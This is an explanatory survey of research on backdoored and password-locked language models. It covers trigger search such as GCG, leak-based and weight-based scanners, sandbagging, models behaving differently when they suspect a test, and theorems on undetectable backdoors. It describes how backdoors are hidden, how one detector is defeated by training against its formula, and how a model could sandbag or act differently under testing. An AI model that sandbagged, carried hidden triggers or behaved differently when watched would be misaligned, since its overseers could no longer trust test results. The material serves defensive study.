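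Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, repeated the coding task with two other models and found that the behaviour was not well hidden. When the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini still wrote insecure code 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 70 per cent. A tester could have noticed this without guessing any trigger. After the researchers removed the 2023 label from the safe examples, Phi-4-mini's rate without a trigger fell to about 15 per cent.

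### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, participants tried to recover planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia language models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model contained 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Participants received the weights, all the target texts, and the triggers for 20 of those texts as practice. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

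A real tester would rarely know the target text. It helps a great deal, because the tester can measure how likely the model is to produce that text and use gradients to increase the likelihood. The most successful method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), works as follows:

1. GCG starts with an arbitrary prompt.
2. For each position in the prompt, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make the target more likely.
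3. It runs the model on a random selection of these replacements and keeps the best one.
4. It repeats the process with the new prompt.

The contest used two scores between 0 and 1. One measured how closely the model's output matched the target. The other measured how closely the submitted prompts matched the planted triggers, based on shared sequences of words. The table gives results for the smaller model.

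| Method | Output matches target | Prompts match planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the practice triggers | – | 0.14–0.17 |
| UAT, an older gradient method | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| ARCA, a method for auditing language models | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning team's prompts nearly always produced the target, but they resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Most participants also scored close to 1 for producing the targets, and even simple search methods without gradients could produce them. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a participant suggests that the gap between this score and the score for resembling the planted triggers grows with model size, but has not yet tested this on larger models.

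Only one value passes the "MAGICHDR" check, so any fuzzer that gets past it has found the constant. In these models, however, many different prompts produced the same target, so a tester who found and blocked twenty of them might still miss the trigger the attacker planted.

The contest had no clean models, so it provides no false-alarm rate. This is a serious gap because an optimised prompt may also force a chosen output from a model that nobody has tampered with. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a verification stage that rewords or disturbs the prompts around a suspected trigger to distinguish planted triggers from other strings with similar effects.

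The two GCG rows also show how much a result can depend on the searcher. One team found that a search went much faster if it started from a trigger for a different target, even when the two targets had nothing obvious in common. A tester who had only run the published code might have concluded that most of the targets were unreachable.

### Recovering triggers from leaked training data

BAIT, which won the two language-model rounds of the TrojAI programme, searches for the text an attacker wants the model to write, without needing to know it in advance. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, it tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible target. If the model then predicts each following token with unusual confidence, BAIT treats the sequence as a planted output. This reveals the target text but not the trigger.

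Bullwinkel and colleagues try to recover the trigger as well. Their scanner needs only the model's files and does no training. It relies on poisoned models having memorised some of the examples that poisoned them:

1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
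2. **Find repeated text.** It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score candidates.** It cuts these strings into short sequences of tokens, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts, and measures its effect on the model.
4. **Test.** It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

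The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, and a lower value is more suspicious:

L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

The first term is low if the model largely ignores the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. The models process the "I HATE YOU" trigger this way, almost separately from the question that follows. The second term is low if the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the third is low if it makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

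Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that wrote "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. With so few clean models, this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent. The published clean-model results cover only the test for fixed outputs, not the one for insecure code.

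The next table compares the scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on the "I HATE YOU" task. ICLScan requires the unwanted behaviour as input, so Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact words.

| Model | Poisoned versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

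BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so its count probably differs slightly. In three of the scanner's five failures on this task, it wrongly identified part of the target phrase, "I HATE YOU", as the trigger, because the model had leaked that phrase too. In the other two, the trigger was not among the repeated strings.

Recovering a trigger this way resembles REDQUEEN's copying of a constant from memory, though this comparison is an inference. In both cases, the tester reads the answer instead of guessing it. But a program must hold the constant to compare input with it directly, while a model may not reproduce its training examples. In the "I HATE YOU" task, between 54 and 95 per cent of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

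These high rates may be partly due to the amount of poison, since half of the examples in that task's data set contained the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed far less in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

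In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's assumption on their own backdoored model. Only about 5 per cent of the backdoor training examples contained the trigger, and they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised those examples. So the scanner's 88 per cent success rate on the "I HATE YOU" models may not apply to more lightly poisoned ones.

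Someone also has to decide what the scanner counts as a suspicious change. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code, and weighted the candidate score differently for the two tasks. Detecting a model that gave subtly bad medical advice would require a third measure.

### Partial triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether learned triggers are as strict as an exact comparison. They made shorter versions of the five-token "I HATE YOU" trigger by choosing some of its tokens at random, tried 100 selections for each length, and counted how often the behaviour appeared.

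All three model families responded to partial triggers, though to different degrees. In gemma-3-270m, a single token caused the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded when at least three tokens were present, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

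The scanner benefited because some models also responded to strings other than the exact trigger. For two of the Gemma models, it recovered only the first part of the trigger, ending at DEPLOY, but that part still worked on every test question. For one Llama model, it returned a vertical bar followed by unrelated and partly garbled words, which also worked every time.

One of the five successes on the coding task is harder to interpret. The scanner returned a string that looks like a fragment of database code, and adding it to prompts more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a kind of partial trigger. But a fragment like this might also lead a clean model to write risky database code.

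*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that the trigger need not match exactly in models with backdoors that switch off their safeguards. Words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt made little difference. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, small changes to a planted trigger could even make the target output more likely, which cannot happen with an exact comparison.

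A trigger can be vastly easier to find if part of it sometimes works by itself. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible five-token triggers. If one of the five tokens works half the time by itself, a tester can try every token on ten prompts each and find it within 500,000 runs. The tester can then add the other tokens one at a time, much as a fuzzer solves a comparison piece by piece after laf-intel splits it. The tester must be able to recognise the behaviour when it appears, which is easy with "I HATE YOU" but much harder with a subtle flaw in a program.

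### Exact triggers

Some models learn to respond only to the exact trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger on which the model still behaves normally. They trained Pythia 6.9B to switch from English to German after a trigger, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after one. Near-trigger accuracy was high for both models.

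This finding and the partial matches that Bullwinkel and colleagues found in the same Llama model could both be true, because a model could ignore a phrase that resembles the trigger but respond to a piece of the real one. The training data also differed. Souly and colleagues included equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, and the model had to refuse those without it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained their models to behave normally on inputs that almost match the trigger. One model quotes Voldemort if a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not if the user only mentions the books. Another gives politically slanted answers only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position.

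A model that answers near misses normally may still process them unusually. Haselhorst and colleagues look for this by comparing the suspect model with a public model they assume is clean. They first train the public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the public model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and measure how much the models' internal states differ.

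The table shows this difference for five backdoors, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Condition for the hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive interest in Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205 | 33 |
| An exact suffix (SPY Lab Trojan 5) | 95 | 5.9 |
| The DEPLOYMENT trigger | 15 | 6.1 |
| Federal employee asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

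Near misses stand out much less than the triggers, but still differ from ordinary prompts. A tester with access to the weights could therefore get closer to a trigger even when the model's outputs suggest that only an exact match works. Steelix similarly detects partial matches inside a program whose output doesn't reveal them, though this parallel is again an inference.

The method ranks prompts for a person to inspect and does not decide whether a model has a backdoor. Its false alarms are ordinary prompts that rank too high. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the top ten of 518 ranked groups of prompts, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. The ranking scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter model and 0.34 for the DEPLOYMENT model. The language model that wrote the prompts was not told about the backdoors, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers.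 They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain such groups. This is more plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter than when it is an arbitrary string.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the suspect model. The tester needs the suspect's weights, the original model it was fine-tuned from, and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of that original, plus one more as a reference. The method compares the suspect's weights with the reference's.

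ΔW is the difference between the two models' versions of a weight matrix W. If the vector x represents a token at that point in the network, the length of ΔW·x measures how differently the two models respond to that token. The method computes this length, σ(k), for every token k in the vocabulary.

These raw values mostly reflect the original model. Even two unrelated clean versions produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each value is:

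z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation for the same token across pairs of clean models. The method returns the token with the highest z(k), excluding punctuation and very short fragments. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

The method identified a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating most of the test triggers, and also trained the models on decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but caused no bad behaviour. In a separate detection test, the method flagged none of six clean models when it adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, and two when it didn't.

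An attacker who knows the scoring formula can defeat the method. Khilar trained eight models to keep the trigger's score low, and the method recovered none of the triggers, although the backdoors worked every time. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places measured, but combining the rankings put another token first. The results may also not carry over to large models. Khilar cites the TrojAI programme's finding that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on large, complex models.

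In all of these experiments, the model learned the behaviour from examples. Someone who constructs the weights directly may be able to hide a backdoor far better, as cryptographers have proved for certain networks.

### Changing the model instead of the input

Some tests change the suspect model to see whether hidden behaviour appears without its trigger, much as T-Fuzz removes a check to reach the code behind it. The Trojan Detection Challenge, however, did not allow participants to edit the weights.

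One use of trigger search is to look for hidden abilities. A password-locked model performs badly on some task unless the prompt contains a password, a form of deliberate underperformance called sandbagging. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their detector on a password-locked version of Gemma-2 that scores close to chance on multiple-choice questions but answers competently when its trigger is present.

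A tester who suspects that a model is password-locked can fine-tune it on a few correct answers without knowing the password. If the model's score then jumps on questions that those examples did not cover, it probably had the knowledge already, since a few answers cannot teach a whole subject. The tester must still guess correctly which ability is hidden and have correct answers to train on.

A tester can add noise to a model without training it on correct answers, but still needs correct answers to score the result. Haselhorst and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues in which random changes to a model's weights or internal states brought out an ability it had been suppressing. Such changes normally make a model worse, so a higher score after adding noise suggests that the model had been performing below its ability.

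A noise test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a backdoor can tolerate some kinds of change better than others. Khilar added noise to thirteen layers of eight backdoored models, matching the size of an ordinary fine-tuning change, and all the triggers still worked. When Khilar instead added changes taken from a clean fine-tuned model, four of the eight backdoors stopped working. These experiments didn't test whether noise reveals the behaviour without the trigger, but they do show that the size of a change alone does not determine its effect.

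Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal state while it processes a prompt. If h is that state, the developer searches for a small change δ that makes the model misbehave, then trains the weights θ so that it behaves well anyway:

minimise over θ: the maximum over small δ of Loss(θ, h + δ)

The hope is that some δ has the same effect inside the network as the hidden trigger would. The developer could then train against the behaviour without knowing which text causes it, whereas ordinary adversarial training depends on finding an actual prompt. But success would not reveal the trigger, so the developer could directly check whether the backdoor was gone only in an experiment where the trigger was already known.

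*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to work back from a change in a model's internal state to the trigger. The researchers looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", instead of arbitrary strings. They found a steering vector, a list of numbers that produces the hidden behaviour when added to the model's internal state. They then compared the vector with interpretable features to try to identify the condition it represented. This worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

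Further training can also weaken a backdoor without revealing it. Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching models on clean text, and the trigger slowly became less effective. The rate of decline depended on how they had earlier mixed the poisoned and clean examples. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes a more targeted experiment, in which researchers train models with eight backdoors, remove one at a time and measure the effect on the others. If removing a known backdoor also weakened unknown ones, developers could do this as a precaution without finding the unknown triggers.

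These changes are much less precise than T-Fuzz's. T-Fuzz reverses a single jump without changing the other instructions, but a learned trigger may have no single part that a tester can switch off. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of triggered prompts.

Changing the model can also cause false alarms like T-Fuzz's, which were crashes in the altered program that no input could cause in the original. Fine-tuning may teach a model new behaviour instead of revealing behaviour it already had. Editing the model's internal state may produce a state that no prompt could. In either case, the tester sees bad behaviour in the altered model but doesn't know whether any input causes it in the original. Running the original on the trigger would answer this, but the tester hasn't found the trigger.

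How much this matters depends on what access people have to the model. If they can download the weights, they can fine-tune the model, so a hidden ability is a concern even if no prompt unlocks it. If they can only send prompts, the tester needs to know whether any prompt unlocks the ability.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

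### When a model recognises a test

A model's behaviour may also depend on a condition that nobody planted, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. A tester can look for signs of this in the reasoning text that a model writes to plan its actions, but these signs may become less reliable. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests of AI systems indicate that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening.

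A model may behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. If it does, good results mainly show how it behaves when it suspects a test. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent tests without a failure, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. With 95 per cent confidence, the full 1,000 runs would put the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent. But for situations where the model does not suspect a test, the tester has only the other 40 runs, which would put the failure rate below about 7 per cent. Even this higher bound assumes that the tester can identify every case of suspicion, including those the model never mentions.

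Running more tests of the same kind would not solve this. The word DEPLOYMENT in the Sleeper Agents experiment represents a difference between testing and real use, and an ordinary test suite might never include it. A model that recognizes tests could also behave differently in them without any trigger phrase, because the tests may contain the cues it needs.

Haselhorst and colleagues mention one check for sandbagging that compares a model's answers to test-like and casual versions of the same questions. A difference would be a warning sign, but a model that treats both versions as possible tests may answer them the same way.

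## What cryptography proves about hidden behaviour in models

A backdoor planted by training a model on poisoned examples often leaves traces in the model's weights or outputs. Someone who controls the whole training process can hide a backdoor much better. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases no practical test can detect such a backdoor.

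In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a method for slightly changing any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank can test the model on its own data, but applications with exactly the right change are so rare that the model's accuracy looks normal.

### What "undetectable" means

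An honest training procedure produces a model h, which answers +1 or −1. The dishonest company produces a different model, h̃, together with a secret key. With the key, it can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

A tester is a program A that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

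|Pr[A outputs 1 on h̃] − Pr[A outputs 1 on h]| is negligible.

"Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a measure of security that roughly corresponds to key length. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n. The definition describes what happens as n grows, so it does not guarantee that a particular key is long enough. A very short key, for example, is easy to guess.

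### Testers who can only run the model

The most general theorem in the paper assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient tester with query access can distinguish from the original. The theorem covers any type of model whose inputs are long enough to hold a digital signature, because the proof uses signatures.

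A related guarantee matters more for red-teaming. Without the key, no efficient tester can find a single input x for which h̃(x) ≠ h(x), even by reading all the weights of h̃. Reading them may reveal that the model checks signatures, much as analysts could read the check in the xz backdoor, but it does not help anyone produce an input that passes.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. If the bank discovered a hundred manipulated loan applications, it could block those hundred but could not use them to construct another.

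The theorem also limits what tests can show about adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a model gets wrong. Even if a future training method guaranteed models without adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could still supply a model in which every input has one, and no efficient tester with query access could tell it from a safe model.

A cautious client might train the delivered model a little further, hoping to damage any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. For every neural network there is another of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same outputs and satisfies

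∇ℓ(w) = 0

for every loss function ℓ, where w stands for the weights. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to this gradient, so it leaves such a network exactly as it was. A client who noticed that training had no effect at all would have good reason to be suspicious, however.

### Testers who can read the weights

Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder, and the 2022 paper's proofs that it is possible cover only certain small networks. One theorem concerns random Fourier features, a training method for networks with a single hidden layer. The method sets that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer.

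This result depends on the assumption that certain problems that involve finding unusually short distances in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, are hard. Under this assumption, for any data distribution and any ε > 0, there is a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. The trigger changes about d^ε of the d numbers in the input, which is about ten numbers if d is 10,000 and ε is 1/4.

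The paper gives a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. This result relies on a different assumption, that nobody can efficiently find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

In both cases, the dishonest trainer changes only the random numbers used in training. A client could therefore verify that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the client could supply the random numbers or have several independent servers generate them together. This works only if the client knows exactly which algorithm to request, so it does not help a client who hires the trainer for its expertise.

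These backdoors have weaknesses too. Anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can work out the key and trigger the behaviour on any other input. Most modern networks continue to train all their layers, and whether the backdoors would survive this was an open question in 2022.

An undetectable backdoor can still give the holder of its key little advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that for the lattice-based version, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

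### Testers with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks, in which the key gives its owner a large advantage. The network must meet three conditions:

- Its first layer is a random matrix that turns n input numbers into a smaller number, m, and does not change during training.
- The other layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too unevenly. The ratio between the most and the least they stretch a distance is β.
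- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of an image.

The hidden behaviour is a collision, meaning two different inputs x and x′ to which the model M gives almost the same output:

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The key-holder can find such a partner for every input. This could matter if, for example, a system compares the model's outputs to decide whether two images match.

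The theorem has two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they are:

1. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most √(m/n). This distance is the largest difference in suspicion that any tester could achieve, even with all the weights and unlimited time.
2. The key-holder's collisions are closer than any that an efficient outsider can find, by a factor of at least 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)). This part assumes that lattice problems are hard.

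If n is 10,000 and m is 100, then √(m/n) is 0.1, so a tester judging a single model with even odds of being backdoored would be right at most about 55 per cent of the time. The key-holder's advantage in finding collisions would be about 10^27 divided by β.

The theorem therefore strengthens the 2022 results by covering deep networks, measuring how useful the key is and removing the limit on the tester's computing power. But a 10-point difference is not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly exact, because a simple measure of the size of the first-layer weights achieves a difference proportional to √(m/n). A tester might therefore notice a pattern across several hundred models from the same supplier, although one model would reveal very little.

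A tester with unlimited time could find a collision by trying every input. Finding one would not prove that anyone had planted it, because honestly trained networks of this type contain collisions too.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The network placed a visibly altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed another picture of a boot. A simple classifier using the network's outputs reached about 89 per cent accuracy, so the network had learned something useful. But the network's first layer turned 784 numbers into 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. The theorem guarantees little at that size, and the researchers leave to future work exactly how detectable such a network is.

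In separate tests on single layers, the planted collisions were hundreds of millions of times closer than the best found by three search algorithms. The theorem does not cover collisions this strong. A tester with unlimited computing power could distinguish such layers from honestly generated ones, although perhaps no practical tester could.

None of these theorems covers an ordinary language model. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to language models that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. In that extension, even the honest models must contain scrambled programs, and the method is far too slow for practical use.

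### Defences that do not need to find the trigger

The impossibility results concern testers who try to find a trigger or decide whether a model has a backdoor. A defender may be able to do something easier, such as checking each input as it arrives or correcting the model's answers. The known methods have different requirements:

| Defence | Access to the model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
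| Averaging over noisy copies of the input | Queries | Correct answers that change gradually, and a limit on how much a trigger alters the input |
| Checking an input when it arrives | Weights | A randomly chosen trigger and a sufficiently simple type of model |
| Combining answers to random inputs | Queries | Correct answers that nearly follow a simple mathematical rule |

The 2022 paper includes the averaging method, in which the defender adds random noise of size σ to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. A trigger that changes the input by much less than σ then has almost no effect. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows σ can also design a trigger too large for the defence to handle.

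### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study defenders who check inputs one at a time. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f*, which must differ from f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
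4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, they could start with a function that had a backdoor and then remove the backdoor. The normal and altered functions would then look alike, and the defender could only guess which one they had.

If the defender has unlimited time, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

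max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)).

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Θ means "up to a constant factor", so detection is reliable if the altered inputs are much rarer than 1/VC.

The defence works by learning a replacement for the suspect function. Suppose ε is one in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and trains a new function on them. There is about an 82 per cent chance that none of these inputs is altered. The defender runs the new function on the input in question, repeats the process with fresh samples, and takes the majority answer. If that answer differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

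This works only if 200,000 examples are enough to learn the normal function. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, the altered inputs would have to be much rarer than one in a billion. The general method also takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists for any efficiently learnable class.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing at detecting hidden behaviour in the class of Boolean circuits of practical size, even when given the trigger and a full description of the circuit. Boolean circuits are networks of simple logical operations that can represent essentially any practical computation.

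For some functions, defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives the answer at the end of the branch it reaches. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits, an original tree and an altered one each have at most 1,000 branch ends, and the two differ on at most one input in 2^60.

The trigger follows one path in the original tree and one in the altered tree. Every input that follows both paths gets the altered answer, so the two paths together must contain at least 60 questions, and at least one of them must contain 30 or more. Fewer than one in a million random inputs follow a path that long in the original tree, so the long path is almost certainly in the altered tree. The defender only has to count the questions and flag any input that needs 30 or more.

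Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which a similar idea fails. Two logical formulas differ on only one of their 2^n possible inputs. Yet each operation in the altered formula receives every possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs. A few dozen random tests would therefore probably exercise every operation with every combination without revealing the difference. The example shows that coverage can be complete while a hidden behaviour remains, although the paper does not discuss coverage.

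### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their method builds on an older way of correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose that a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, but gives wrong results for a randomly placed 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses P to compute

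(x + u) + (y − u).

The random number cancels out, so the correct result is still x + y. This takes three calls to P, and at least one is wrong about 39 per cent of the time. That is worse than a single call on average, but the user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common result. Even if P is always wrong about one particular x + y, the user gets the right answer without knowing which inputs P gets wrong.

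To protect a model, the defender similarly replaces a suspicious input with several random ones and combines the model's answers to get the result. Each random input looks like ordinary data by itself, so it is unlikely to contain a trigger. This is more robust than adding noise, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one without noticeably affecting its overall accuracy.

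The combination works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it can correct individual answers when the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. They also prove that it can produce an entire clean model when the true answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree or a function that depends on only a few input bits.

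The method's only assumption about the suspect model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can check. It also works when the attacker chooses which input to corrupt, whereas Christiano and colleagues require a random trigger. But someone must know what kind of rule the correct answers follow. This is easy for adding numbers, but nobody has a comparable rule for the correct response to an arbitrary question, so the theorem does not yet provide a way to clean a chatbot.

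### The factors of RSA-2048

Alignment researchers discussed an extreme case of this problem before these theorems appeared. In posts from 2019, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger considered a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two undisclosed primes. A computer can check two proposed factors almost instantly by multiplying them, but finding the factors is far beyond current methods.

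Developers could not use ordinary adversarial training to remove the bad behaviour, because they could not produce an input that causes it. They also could not distinguish the model from a safe one by querying it.

The bad behaviour cannot occur until someone factors the number. The thought experiment is still worrying because a condition that testers cannot create today may arise later, after people have come to rely on the model. A backdoor based on signatures is more immediately dangerous because someone already holds the key.

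One response is relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger described in 2019. The adversary describes a type of input, such as "one that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than supplying an actual input. The overseer then tries to work out how the model would behave on such an input. Latent adversarial training applies a similar idea by changing the model's internal state directly.

This approach resembles how T-Fuzz reverses a check it cannot pass, though the comparison is an inference. The approach requires access to the weights and a way to recognise what the model's internal states mean. The undetectability theorems for small networks suggest that a deliberate attacker could sometimes prevent this. The signature-based theorem does not support that conclusion, because it leaves open whether someone reading the weights could spot the check.

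The strength of such a barrier also depends on its size. Researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number from the same series of published challenges, in February 2020. In September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an 896-bit challenge number had been factored with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude.

If a model's trigger had been the factors of RSA-250, testers could not have produced it in 2019 but could have looked it up by March 2020. Factoring RSA-2048 would take roughly 200 billion times as much work as RSA-250, by the standard estimate for the best known factoring method. A large enough quantum computer could factor it efficiently, but no efficient quantum method is known for the lattice problems behind the newer theorems.

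### Whether ordinary training could produce such a check

The undetectability theorems all involve someone who deliberately alters a model. There is evidence that training on examples alone cannot install checks of the hardest kind.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a hidden rule V, where V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a set S of examples, and the rule influences training only through the labels that mark some of them as triggers. Let B(Train(S), x) be 1 if the trained model misbehaves on x. If the model misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and wrongly reacts to at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, then

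Pr[B(Train(S), x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

Anyone who successfully trains the model to follow V has also found a way to learn V from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, then no efficient training procedure can install it through labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight and the results were added. The list was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The table gives accuracy after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

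| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, examples from training | 90–94% | 82–87% |
| Poisoned model, new examples | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender's model, new examples | 85–93% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that helped with new ones. The experiment doesn't rule out that models could learn the rule with far more data or a different training method. But the result agrees with older theoretical results that Kaneko cites on parity, a simpler rule that gradient descent also fails to learn.

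A parity rule checks whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd. If a learner gets all but one of the positions right, its answers still agree with the true rule on only half of all inputs, the same as a completely wrong guess. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no indication that it is close. This resembles the problem that stops AFL at "MAGICHDR", though the parallel is an inference. Ordinary algebra can still recover the secret positions from slightly more examples than the input has positions, much as it can solve CRC-32.

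Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce a check for the factors of RSA-2048. The training data doesn't contain them, so checking for them wouldn't improve a model's performance in training. If someone who knew the factors added them to the data, the model might memorise them. A tester might then recover them from the weights, as researchers have recovered other memorised triggers. Both points are inferences from how training works.

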